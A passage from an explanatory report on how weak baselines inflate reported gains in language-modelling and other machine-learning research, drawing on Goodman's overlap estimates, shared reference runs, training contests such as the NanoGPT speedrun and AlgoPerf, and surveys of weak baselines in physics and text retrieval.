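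He therefore compared models of similar strength. He assumed that a cache contains almost nothing that a grammar model knows, so the gain from mixing the structured model with a cached trigram shows what to expect without overlap. The cached trigram had a perplexity of 143.4, and mixing lowered it to 130.7, or by 8.8%. A clustered model started at almost the same perplexity, 144.7, but mixing lowered it only to 137.0, or by 5.3%. The estimated overlap is

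$$1 - \frac{5.3}{8.8} \approx 40\%$$

Goodman repeated this with other models, each matched to a cached trigram of about the same strength.

| Model mixed with the structured model | Its perplexity alone | Reduction from mixing | Reduction for the matching cache | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram | 160.0 | 9.9% | 10.5% | 6% |
| Skipping model | 157.0 | 8.5% | 9.8% | 13% |
| Kneser-Ney trigram | 144.9 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 23% |
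| Clustered model | 144.7 | 5.3% | 8.8% | 40% |
| Clustered skipping model | 143.6 | 5.0% | 8.8% | 43% |

If the overlap were 40%, the earlier example would fall well inside its range. The better smoothing would improve the new method by 60% of the 0.234 bits it gives the baseline, lowering the new method's perplexity to 87.1. The gain over the strong baseline would then be 0.228 bits, a 15% reduction in perplexity instead of 5.9%.

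Goodman called mixing a crude way to combine information, though he knew of none that was much better. He questioned the whole evaluation because of the odd 23% figure for Kneser-Ney smoothing. He also couldn't test the strongest count-based models, such as a clustered one with Kneser-Ney smoothing, because none of his cached trigrams was good enough to match them.

The overlap estimates also depend on the assumption that a grammar model and a cache share no information. If they do share some, the 8.8% is too low a standard and all the overlaps are underestimates. Goodman ran a second test, comparing how each model changed the probability of individual words relative to a plain trigram, and the similar results give the estimates some support. He was reasonably confident that at least about 40% of the structured model's gain came from the kind of information that clusters provide. Chelba,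 one of the model's developers, ran the experiments with him but drew the opposite, more optimistic lesson from them.

### Shared reference runs

Comparisons would need fewer corrections if researchers all measured against the same well-trained models. Nezhurina and colleagues built open-sci-ref for this purpose. They trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on nine data sets, using a single documented recipe and up to a trillion tokens. They released the final models, intermediate versions, training logs, code and test results, so anyone with a new data set can train the same model design on it and compare the scores directly.

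To check that its recipe was a strong baseline, one research team compared its models with Hugging Face reference models of the same size, trained on the same two data sets. The team trained each model on 300 billion tokens, while Hugging Face used 350 billion. With the first data set, the team's model averaged 54.8% and Hugging Face's averaged 50.6%. With the second, the averages were 56.7% and 54.1%. An author who used the new recipe but took Hugging Face's model as the baseline could therefore have reported a gain of three or four points without changing the data.

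Reference runs at several sizes can also expose misleading claims about how much a training recipe improves with scale. Suppose a developer's small model scores 52% and the large one 70%, so the recipe appears to benefit greatly from scale. If a well-trained small model would have scored 57%, more than a quarter of the 18-point rise comes from the small model being poorly trained. Nezhurina and colleagues give EuroLLM-1.7B as an example of a small model that could exaggerate the benefit of scale in this way.

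Comparing data sets at a single model size can also be misleading. The MixtureVitae data set ranked eighth of nine with the smallest models and fourth with the largest. Most of its rise in average score came from two tests on which instruction-like training text seems to help. Its overall average was almost the same as FineWeb-Edu's, but on the other nine tests it still averaged five points lower.

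The suite has limits as a baseline. Nezhurina and colleagues tuned the recipe on models with 1.3 billion parameters and two data sets, then used it unchanged for the other sizes and data sets, so it may suit some better than others. The suite covers one tokenizer and one type of architecture. Checkpoints from partway through training are poor baselines for shorter runs, because the learning rate stays constant until the last fifth of training. So far, the evidence that the suite helps comes from its developers. It shows that the baselines are strong, but doesn't show that other researchers have begun to use them.

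### Contests in which rivals improve the baseline

A training contest gives people other than a method's authors a reason to tune the baseline. In the NanoGPT speedrun, started by the researcher Keller Jordan, participants train a small language model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible. Each record becomes the baseline for the next. If a record includes a component that doesn't help, a rival can remove it and take the record.

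Measuring each entry against the previous record keeps a new method from getting credit for other improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the first record as 45 minutes. A tuned learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions cut this to 31.4 minutes, and Muon then cut it to 24.9. The Muon entry was therefore 1.26 times as fast as the previous record. If Muon's inventors had made all these changes at once and compared the result with the original program, they could have reported a speedup of 1.8 times.

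The main contest is less useful for finding out what led to a new record. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, object that participants may change the optimizer and the architecture together, and that such short runs give an incomplete picture of longer ones. An analysis of the contest, *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, adds that the contest misses effects that depend on scale and suffers from "benchmark hacking".

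*Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a similar project for models of databases, reports a record about eight times as fast as the original program, but describes its list of records as chronological, not as controlled comparisons. Training took only 40% of the record time, and checking the result took the rest. Training also stopped before the learning rate had reached its peak, so the record is weak evidence of which optimizer would do best in a longer run. The researchers ran a separate matched comparison to find out which changes had helped.

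### A contest for optimizers only

The speedrun's Track 3 fixes the model, data and architecture, and counts training steps instead of time. *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization* (2026) gives its rule against lucky seeds. The mean loss L̄ over n runs must satisfy

$$(3.28 - \bar{L})\sqrt{n} \ge 0.004$$

where 3.28 is the target. Individual runs vary by about 0.0013, so the rule requires the mean to be about three standard errors below the target. An optimizer that only just reaches 3.28 on average would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

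The rule doesn't account for how many optimizers someone tries. A participant who tested a thousand borderline versions could expect one to pass by luck, and would need to rerun that version with new seeds.

A good public baseline makes reported gains smaller. By mid-2026, a tuned version of plain Muon reached the target in 3,325 steps. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) started its AI research agent from that version so that it couldn't get "easy wins from an undertuned starting point". Later tuning brought plain Muon down to 3,250 steps. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026) compared a new optimizer with ten public runs of the 3,250-step version and reported 3,200 steps, a saving of 1.54%. The saving would have been 3.8% against the 3,325-step version, but more than half of it would have come from that version's weaker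 tuning.

Contest baselines can also be too strong for a fair test of a new idea. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that some of the speedrun programs it used had been heavily tuned for Muon, while its experiments tuned only the learning rate and the settings specific to the new optimizer. A win under these conditions is convincing, but a new method that loses may only need more tuning.

AI agents have had the same problem. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 runs on Track 3 in two weeks. The better one got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. But when the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always retune basic settings such as the learning rate, and they may have dropped good ideas, including SOAP, too early. They also tended to add components without checking whether the old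 ones still helped. Removing components one at a time, with some retuning, saved about 20 steps on the best entry, a third of its lead over the human record.

### AlgoPerf and the cost of tuning

AlgoPerf, a contest run by the industry group MLCommons, measures running time on fixed hardware across several kinds of tasks. It has two sets of rules for tuning. Under one, participants submit a range of settings and the organisers try a sample from it on each task. Under the other, called self-tuning, a method must use the same settings on every task or adjust them itself during the timed run. Only the batch size may differ between tasks.

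According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), only one self-tuning entry in the first competition beat the organisers' baseline. That entry, Schedule-Free AdamW, is a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, and it trained about 8% faster on average. This is far less than the twofold speedups that many optimizer papers claim, but using the same settings for several tasks is harder than tuning for language models alone.

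Kasimbeg and colleagues report that Schedule-Free AdamW won again in the updated contest, which added a language-model task and had 13 self-tuning entries. The second-placed entry nominally used a newer optimizer, AdEMAMix, but its settings made it practically the same as AdamW, and the researchers call it "just a very well-tuned AdamW submission". This is good evidence that a carefully tuned standard method can beat most of its rivals when someone has a reason to tune it.

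Readers shouldn't treat this as a ranking of language-model optimizers. Muon came sixth, but an entry gets no credit for a task if it narrowly misses the target. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, Muon came first. Even the winner reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. The same algorithm written for a different software framework succeeded on a different set of tasks, probably because it ran at a different speed. Muon's place therefore doesn't contradict the smaller speedups that Wen and colleagues found on language models.

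Contests also don't test every kind of claim. They work best when a run takes little enough compute that many people can repeat it. A developer who trains a very large model once can't expect rivals to improve the baseline it is compared with.

### Releasing models, logs and individual answers

Readers can run some checks only when authors release more than the paper. If both the starting model and the trained one are public, anyone can test them with the same prompt and temperature. The dispute over random rewards stayed unsettled partly because critics believed the trained models weren't available.

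Releasing each model's answer to every question takes much less space and computation. Readers can then score correct answers that the original parser missed. They can also measure the noise more precisely, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. Let b be the number of questions that only the new model solves, c the number that only the old one solves, and N the total. The gain is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

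$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose the old model solves 67% of 500 questions and the new one 70%. With only these two percentages, a reader has to treat the results as independent, which gives the difference a standard error of 2.9 points, about as large as the gain. If the released answers show that 30 questions were solved only by the new model and 15 only by the old one, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and the three-point gain is much more convincing. This calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, so it doesn't replace repeated training runs.

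Readers can use training logs to correct mistaken accounts of an experiment. Claude Code, one of Prime Intellect's two agents, wrote that the other agent had never repeated its results with several seeds in one phase of the project. When the researchers questioned this, Claude found the runs, which it had overlooked because their file names followed a different pattern. Prime Intellect has since published the logs of all of the roughly 10,000 runs. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* states that AlgoPerf's entries and training logs are also public under an open licence.

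A link to released code isn't enough to check a comparison. Leech and colleagues describe authors who upload empty files to satisfy a journal or conference that requires code but seldom inspects it. For closed models, even complete code may not reproduce a result, because the developer can change the model without changing its name. In one collection of 63 commercial prediction services, the performance of more than 60% changed substantially over time. Stoltz and colleagues therefore advise social scientists to start with small, open models that others can run again later.

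### What the paper alone can't show

Readers can't detect some faults from the paper alone. They can't tell how many settings, seeds or benchmarks the authors tried but didn't report. A results table also won't reveal faults in the training code, such as the missing gradients in DeepSpeed. If the training data are secret, readers can't tell whether the data included the test. Leech and colleagues cite a case in which a single exposure to a programming test raised Gemini Ultra's score on it from 74.4% to 89.0%, a larger gain than most new methods achieve.

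Fuller reporting would help, but Leech and colleagues doubt it would be enough, because supplements can already run to hundreds of pages. They think a deeper cause is a publication process that makes researchers certify their own results as the best.

A reader cannot calculate the result of an experiment that nobody has run. If a paper tried only one learning rate for its baseline, a reader can see that the comparison is unfair but not how much better the baseline could have done. Results from similar papers may suggest a range, but finding the actual figure requires tuning the baseline and running it again.

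## How common weak baselines are, and whether progress is illusory

Correcting one paper's comparison reveals little about the rest of the field. When Goodman wrote that "Progress is Illusory", he meant language modelling as a whole, and researchers in other fields have since made similar complaints. The argument has three steps:

1. Most papers compare their new method with a weak baseline.
2. Against a strong baseline, the reported gains shrink or vanish.
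3. Therefore the field has made little real progress.

There is good evidence from some fields that weak baselines are common and that many reported gains disappear when the baseline is strong. But a field can still make real progress when both are true, so the claim that progress is illusory needs separate evidence.

### Counting weak baselines

The best-known count of weak baselines comes from physics. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that use neural networks to solve the differential equations that describe fluids. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline. Leech et al. and Stoltz et al. both cite this figure when discussing language models.

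McGreivy and Hakim tried to find every relevant paper published up to April 2023. They searched the publications of every author they knew in the field and all papers that cited either of two key articles. They found 358 candidates, and 82 of these compared the speed or computing requirements of a neural solver with those of a standard method. Four of the 82 reported that the neural solver did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

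Each comparison had to meet two rules. The first was that the solvers must have equal accuracy or equal running time, because a standard solver can also run faster at lower precision. The second was that the standard method must be an efficient one for the equation in question. Of the 60 papers that failed, 25 clearly broke the second rule, so the other 35 broke only the first. A typical mistake is to time a rough neural solution against the high-precision solver that generated its training data.

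For text retrieval, Yang and colleagues collected 109 papers from 2005 to 2018 with usable scores on Robust04, the news collection that Lin used. They searched eleven journals and conferences and added a few papers from Google Scholar. In 36 papers (33%), the baseline scored below the median system in the original 2004 evaluation. The same was true of 44% of the 18 papers on neural methods.

The share of baselines that count as weak depends heavily on the standard used. In 65 of the 109 papers (60%), even the best new method scored below an untuned version of RM3, the query-expansion method in Lin's baseline. If those methods beat their own baselines, as papers usually report, at least 60% of the baselines were also weaker than untuned RM3. RM3 dates from 2004, so most of the authors could have used it, although the software that Yang and colleagues ran is newer. Some of the papers were about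 speed or other matters, so their low scores aren't necessarily a fault.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for language models in general. Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices but say they don't estimate how common these are. The closest recent figure covers only papers on LoRA variants. Lee and colleagues' 2026 audit found that 46 of 64 such papers had not properly tuned plain LoRA's learning rate.

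| Field | Papers | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations | 76 | Unequal accuracy or an inefficient standard method | 79% |
| Text retrieval | 109 | Baseline below the median system of 2004 | 33% |
| LoRA variants | 64 | Fewer than three learning rates tried for plain LoRA | 72% |

The first two rows measure how good the baseline was, while the LoRA audit measures how carefully the authors tuned it. These can differ because an untuned baseline can have a good learning rate by luck.

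*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) is a much larger survey, covering 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 in a field closer to language modelling. A growing number of these papers drew conclusions only from differences in BLEU, an automatic score for translations, without a significance test or human evaluation. Recent papers also tended to copy scores from earlier work without confirming that the data were the same. The survey is evidence of non-comparable comparisons, but it doesn't show how many baselines were weak.

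Language research may have fewer missing baselines than retrieval research. Lin wrote in 2018 that language researchers customarily copy the results table from the best previous paper and add their own row, which makes it hard to leave out a better method. But this custom also spreads faulty scores from paper to paper, as happened with the supervised baseline in the Prefix-RFT paper. The 79% figure from research on fluid equations could therefore be too high or too low for language models.

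### What happens to the gains

McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method now beat the neural solver. In the other three, the neural solver still won, but by less. Four of the ten show the range:

| Published result for the neural solver | Result against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|
| 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 4 to 8 times fewer numbers needed to describe the solution | 2 to 4 times fewer |
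| 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 24 times faster | 10 times slower |

If the same proportions held for all 60 papers with weak baselines, 42 of the 76 claims would be false and 34 would survive in some form. This estimate is rough because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple problems. They also noticed that papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains, so the largest gains were the most likely to come from papers with weak baselines.

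*Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) tested the same search techniques on weak and strong baselines. The techniques diversify search results, reordering them to cover several meanings of a query, such as the car and the animal for "jaguar". The study applied them to the results of 71 systems from TREC, an annual evaluation in which research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries. Some versions of the techniques used TREC's own list of each query's meanings, which a real search engine wouldn't have.

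The table gives the percentage of systems that improved significantly and, in the last column, the percentage of strong systems that got significantly worse.

| Technique | Source of meanings | 19 weak systems | 42 medium systems | 10 strong systems | Strong systems made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | TREC's list | 95% | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| IASelect | TREC's list | 95% | 69% | 30% | 0% |
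| IASelect | Web directory | 26% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| FLA | None | 42% | 17% | 0% | 20% |

The strong systems still had room for improvement, since an ideal reordering scored 24% higher on average than the diversified results. Yet when Kharazmi and colleagues looked at seven published papers on new diversification methods, none had used a baseline from the strong group.

Diversification may still help strong systems. Yang and colleagues cite a later study by Akcay and colleagues in which it did, after better parameter tuning. A technique can fail to improve a strong baseline because it is poorly tuned, as may have happened to Muon and SOAP at 1.2 billion parameters.

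Retests of language-modelling claims have had mixed results. PiSSA's lead over plain LoRA almost disappeared after tuning, Muon's claimed twofold speedup shrank, and the neural language model of 2000 kept its lead when its inventors later added better n-gram baselines. The share of retested claims that shrink or disappear probably overstates the problem, because researchers have more reason to retest a famous or suspicious result than an ordinary one.

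### Why weak comparisons can hide real progress

The size of a gain over a baseline doesn't show whether a field's best system is improving. Suppose two fields each publish three papers in a row, and every paper compares its new model with the same old trigram model, which has a perplexity of 100.

| | Field A: perplexity | Field A: reported gain | Field B: perplexity | Field B: reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
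| Paper 1 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| Paper 2 | 76 | 24% | 82 | 18% |
| Paper 3 | 72 | 28% | 81 | 19% |

In both field A and field B, papers 2 and 3 use weak baselines and greatly exaggerate their contributions. Yet field A is improving by about 5% per paper, while field B has not improved since paper 1. Counting weak baselines therefore doesn't show which field is progressing. That requires tracking scores over time on the same test.

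*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a 2009 workshop paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, tabulated scores from 108 text retrieval papers published at two main conferences between 1998 and 2008. Scores on the standard task of ranking documents for a query showed no upward trend. Only three papers beat the best automatic system from the original evaluation of the collection they used. On one collection, Terrier, a free search engine released in 2005, scored higher than all but four of the results published after its release.

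*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) reports that baselines often scored below the median original system. Ten years later, Yang and colleagues still saw no clear upward trend in scores on Robust04, and the highest score they found, 0.3686, dated from 2009.

These findings are strong evidence of stagnation on particular tests, but they are easy to overstate. Armstrong and colleagues also found steady improvement on a different task, finding the key web pages on a topic. Kharazmi and colleagues point out that the best original systems often read a long description of what the user wanted, while many later papers used only a short title. When they compared only title-based results, later papers had beaten the best original score more than once on every collection they replotted, and most later papers had beaten it on two of those collections. Part of the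 apparent stagnation therefore came from comparing systems that were given different inputs.

The stagnation also didn't last. Lin acknowledged this in *The neural hype, justified!* after pretrained models arrived. Weak baselines in earlier papers hadn't stopped the field from finding an approach that worked.

The best neural language models improved a great deal, even though most of the claimed wins of newer designs didn't hold up. Part of the improvement came from better training of an old design, the LSTM. On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned in 2017 had a perplexity 26% lower than a standard LSTM of 2014, a gain of 0.43 bits per word.

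Rising scores can also mislead. When many groups choose their designs and settings by what worked on the same test, the field gradually fits its models to that test, which Leech and colleagues call meta-contamination. More computation and more training text also raise scores without any new method. So although rising scores are good evidence that systems have improved, they are weak evidence about which idea was responsible.

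Adoption by practitioners is a useful second check, since they have to deal with a method's drawbacks. In 2001, adoption supported Goodman's pessimism, since commercial speech recognisers still used trigrams. Caches needed little computation and were widely available, but products often turned them off by default. A cache makes a misheard word more likely to come up again unless the user corrects it, and users didn't reliably do so. Neural networks later replaced n-grams as the usual language models, which would be hard to explain if all the progress had been illusory. Adoption is a crude measure, though, because developers also follow fashion and use whatever their software supports.

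### Do separate gains add up?

Goodman found that several improvements to n-gram models kept most of their gains when combined. If each technique had helped only because the baseline lacked something that older techniques already provided, combining them would have brought little. He measured longer n-grams, caching, clustering, skipping and sentence mixtures separately against a Kneser-Ney trigram. On his largest training set, the separate gains added up to about 0.9 bits per word, and the combined model gained about 0.8 bits, or 89% of the sum. That is a 43% reduction in perplexity, compared with the 46% expected if the gains had added up fully.

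The gains from some pairs of techniques overlapped much more. Using 32 sentence types improved a trigram model by 0.27 bits but a 5-gram model by only 0.18, a third less. Other techniques, such as 5-grams and Kneser-Ney smoothing, strengthened each other. Despite the pessimistic heading in his diatribe, Goodman concluded that "progress in language modeling continues to be made".

Goodman's result is compatible with the finding that published gains in retrieval didn't accumulate, because the two studies measured different things. Goodman put all the techniques into one system and tuned their settings together. Armstrong and colleagues surveyed papers by many groups, each of which usually started again from a baseline of its own choice. Gains can't accumulate in a literature if nobody builds on the previous best system, even if the techniques would work well together.

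Armstrong and colleagues' own experiment supports this explanation. They switched common retrieval techniques on and off in a single search engine and, according to Kharazmi and colleagues, found that the gains were additive on average, though not in every case. In the later tests of diversification, gains almost never carried over to strong systems. Kharazmi and colleagues suggest that early techniques may have been effective enough to help almost any system, while later improvements are smaller and need more careful testing.

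Goodman's 89% probably overstates how well an average published idea would combine with others. He chose techniques already known to work, while a random selection from the literature would include some that have no effect. His team also worked to fit the techniques together.

### Causes that don't require bad faith

Researchers spend months learning which settings suit their own method, but they may have used the baseline for only a few days. McGreivy and Hakim note that even experienced specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest for a given equation, and many developers of the neural solvers came from machine learning. Baselines with the same name can also perform differently. Lin cites a comparison of four search systems that were all described as using BM25 but differed substantially in the quality of their rankings. A researcher could compare against the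 worst of the four and still truthfully report using a standard baseline.

Tuning also takes money and time, and researchers have little reason to spend either on a competing method. Comparisons that happen to favour the new method are then more likely to be published. Suppose many teams test methods that are only as good as the baseline, and luck and uneven tuning give the measured differences a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point. If journals accept only leads of at least one point, about 16% of the teams can publish, and their average lead will be about 1.5 points. All of these published gains would be false, even if every team reported its result honestly.

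McGreivy and Hakim found signs that unfavourable results go unreported. In a random sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned how well a method worked, 220 gave only positive results and none gave only negative ones. They also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 5 of these papers' abstracts compared efficiency with a standard method, whereas 61 of the 76 abstracts from papers that claimed to beat a standard method did. Authors may leave out a comparison because the answer is already well known, so the gap may not be due purely to bias. Still, a reader who relies on the abstracts will get too favourable a picture of neural solvers.

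Leech and colleagues point out that commercial developers also want to build the best product and attract attention, and neither aim requires a fair comparison. They see nothing wrong with this until a company presents the result as a scientific finding.

### The case for modest baselines

Some researchers defend modest baselines on principle, treating strength as one criterion among several. A simple system makes it easier to see what a new component does, because fewer other parts interact with it. Kharazmi and colleagues cite a tutorial by Metzler and Kurland that advises choosing a baseline that uses the same principles and framework as the new method and is informative about the hypothesis.

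The best system may also be secret or depend on private data, such as a search company's click records. If reviewers insisted on the strongest baseline in every paper, only rich laboratories could publish on some topics. New approaches also need time. Lin gives the example of language models for search in the 1990s, which at first weren't clearly better than BM25 but gave researchers a new way to think about the problem. He wouldn't have objected to neural papers that admitted they fell short of the best results and claimed to offer insight instead.

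These are good reasons to publish such work, but they don't show that the new method would improve the best systems. Kharazmi and colleagues tested whether several modest baselines could replace one strong one. Even when a technique significantly improved at least three quarters of the weak systems, they could predict only that it probably wouldn't harm a strong one.

The missing baseline often needs little computation, which also weakens the objection that running it would take too much. For the 35 papers on fluid equations that failed only the accuracy rule, running the same solver at a lower resolution would have fixed the problem and taken less computation. Lin's keyword search needs far less computation than the neural models it matched. The objection is much stronger in pretraining, where a properly tuned baseline can require many runs that each take as much computation as the one under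 test.

### Research agents as baseline builders

AI agents could make strong baselines easier to build, and early results from 2026 are encouraging when building the baseline is the agent's whole task. In a study by Ellington and colleagues, the agent's baselines matched or beat a third of the published methods. If those methods had beaten every baseline in their own papers, the agent's baselines were stronger than the papers' baselines in at least those cases.

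Agents looking for a new method can still make unfair comparisons. When Prime Intellect's agents failed to retune the learning rate for a new optimizer, they put the new method at a disadvantage, which is the reverse of the usual human mistake. But they had inherited their strong baseline from human competitors, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully they would have tuned their own. A direct test would give people and agents the same new method and computing budget, ask each group to measure the method's gain over a baseline it tuned itself, and then check both baselines against a much more thorough search.
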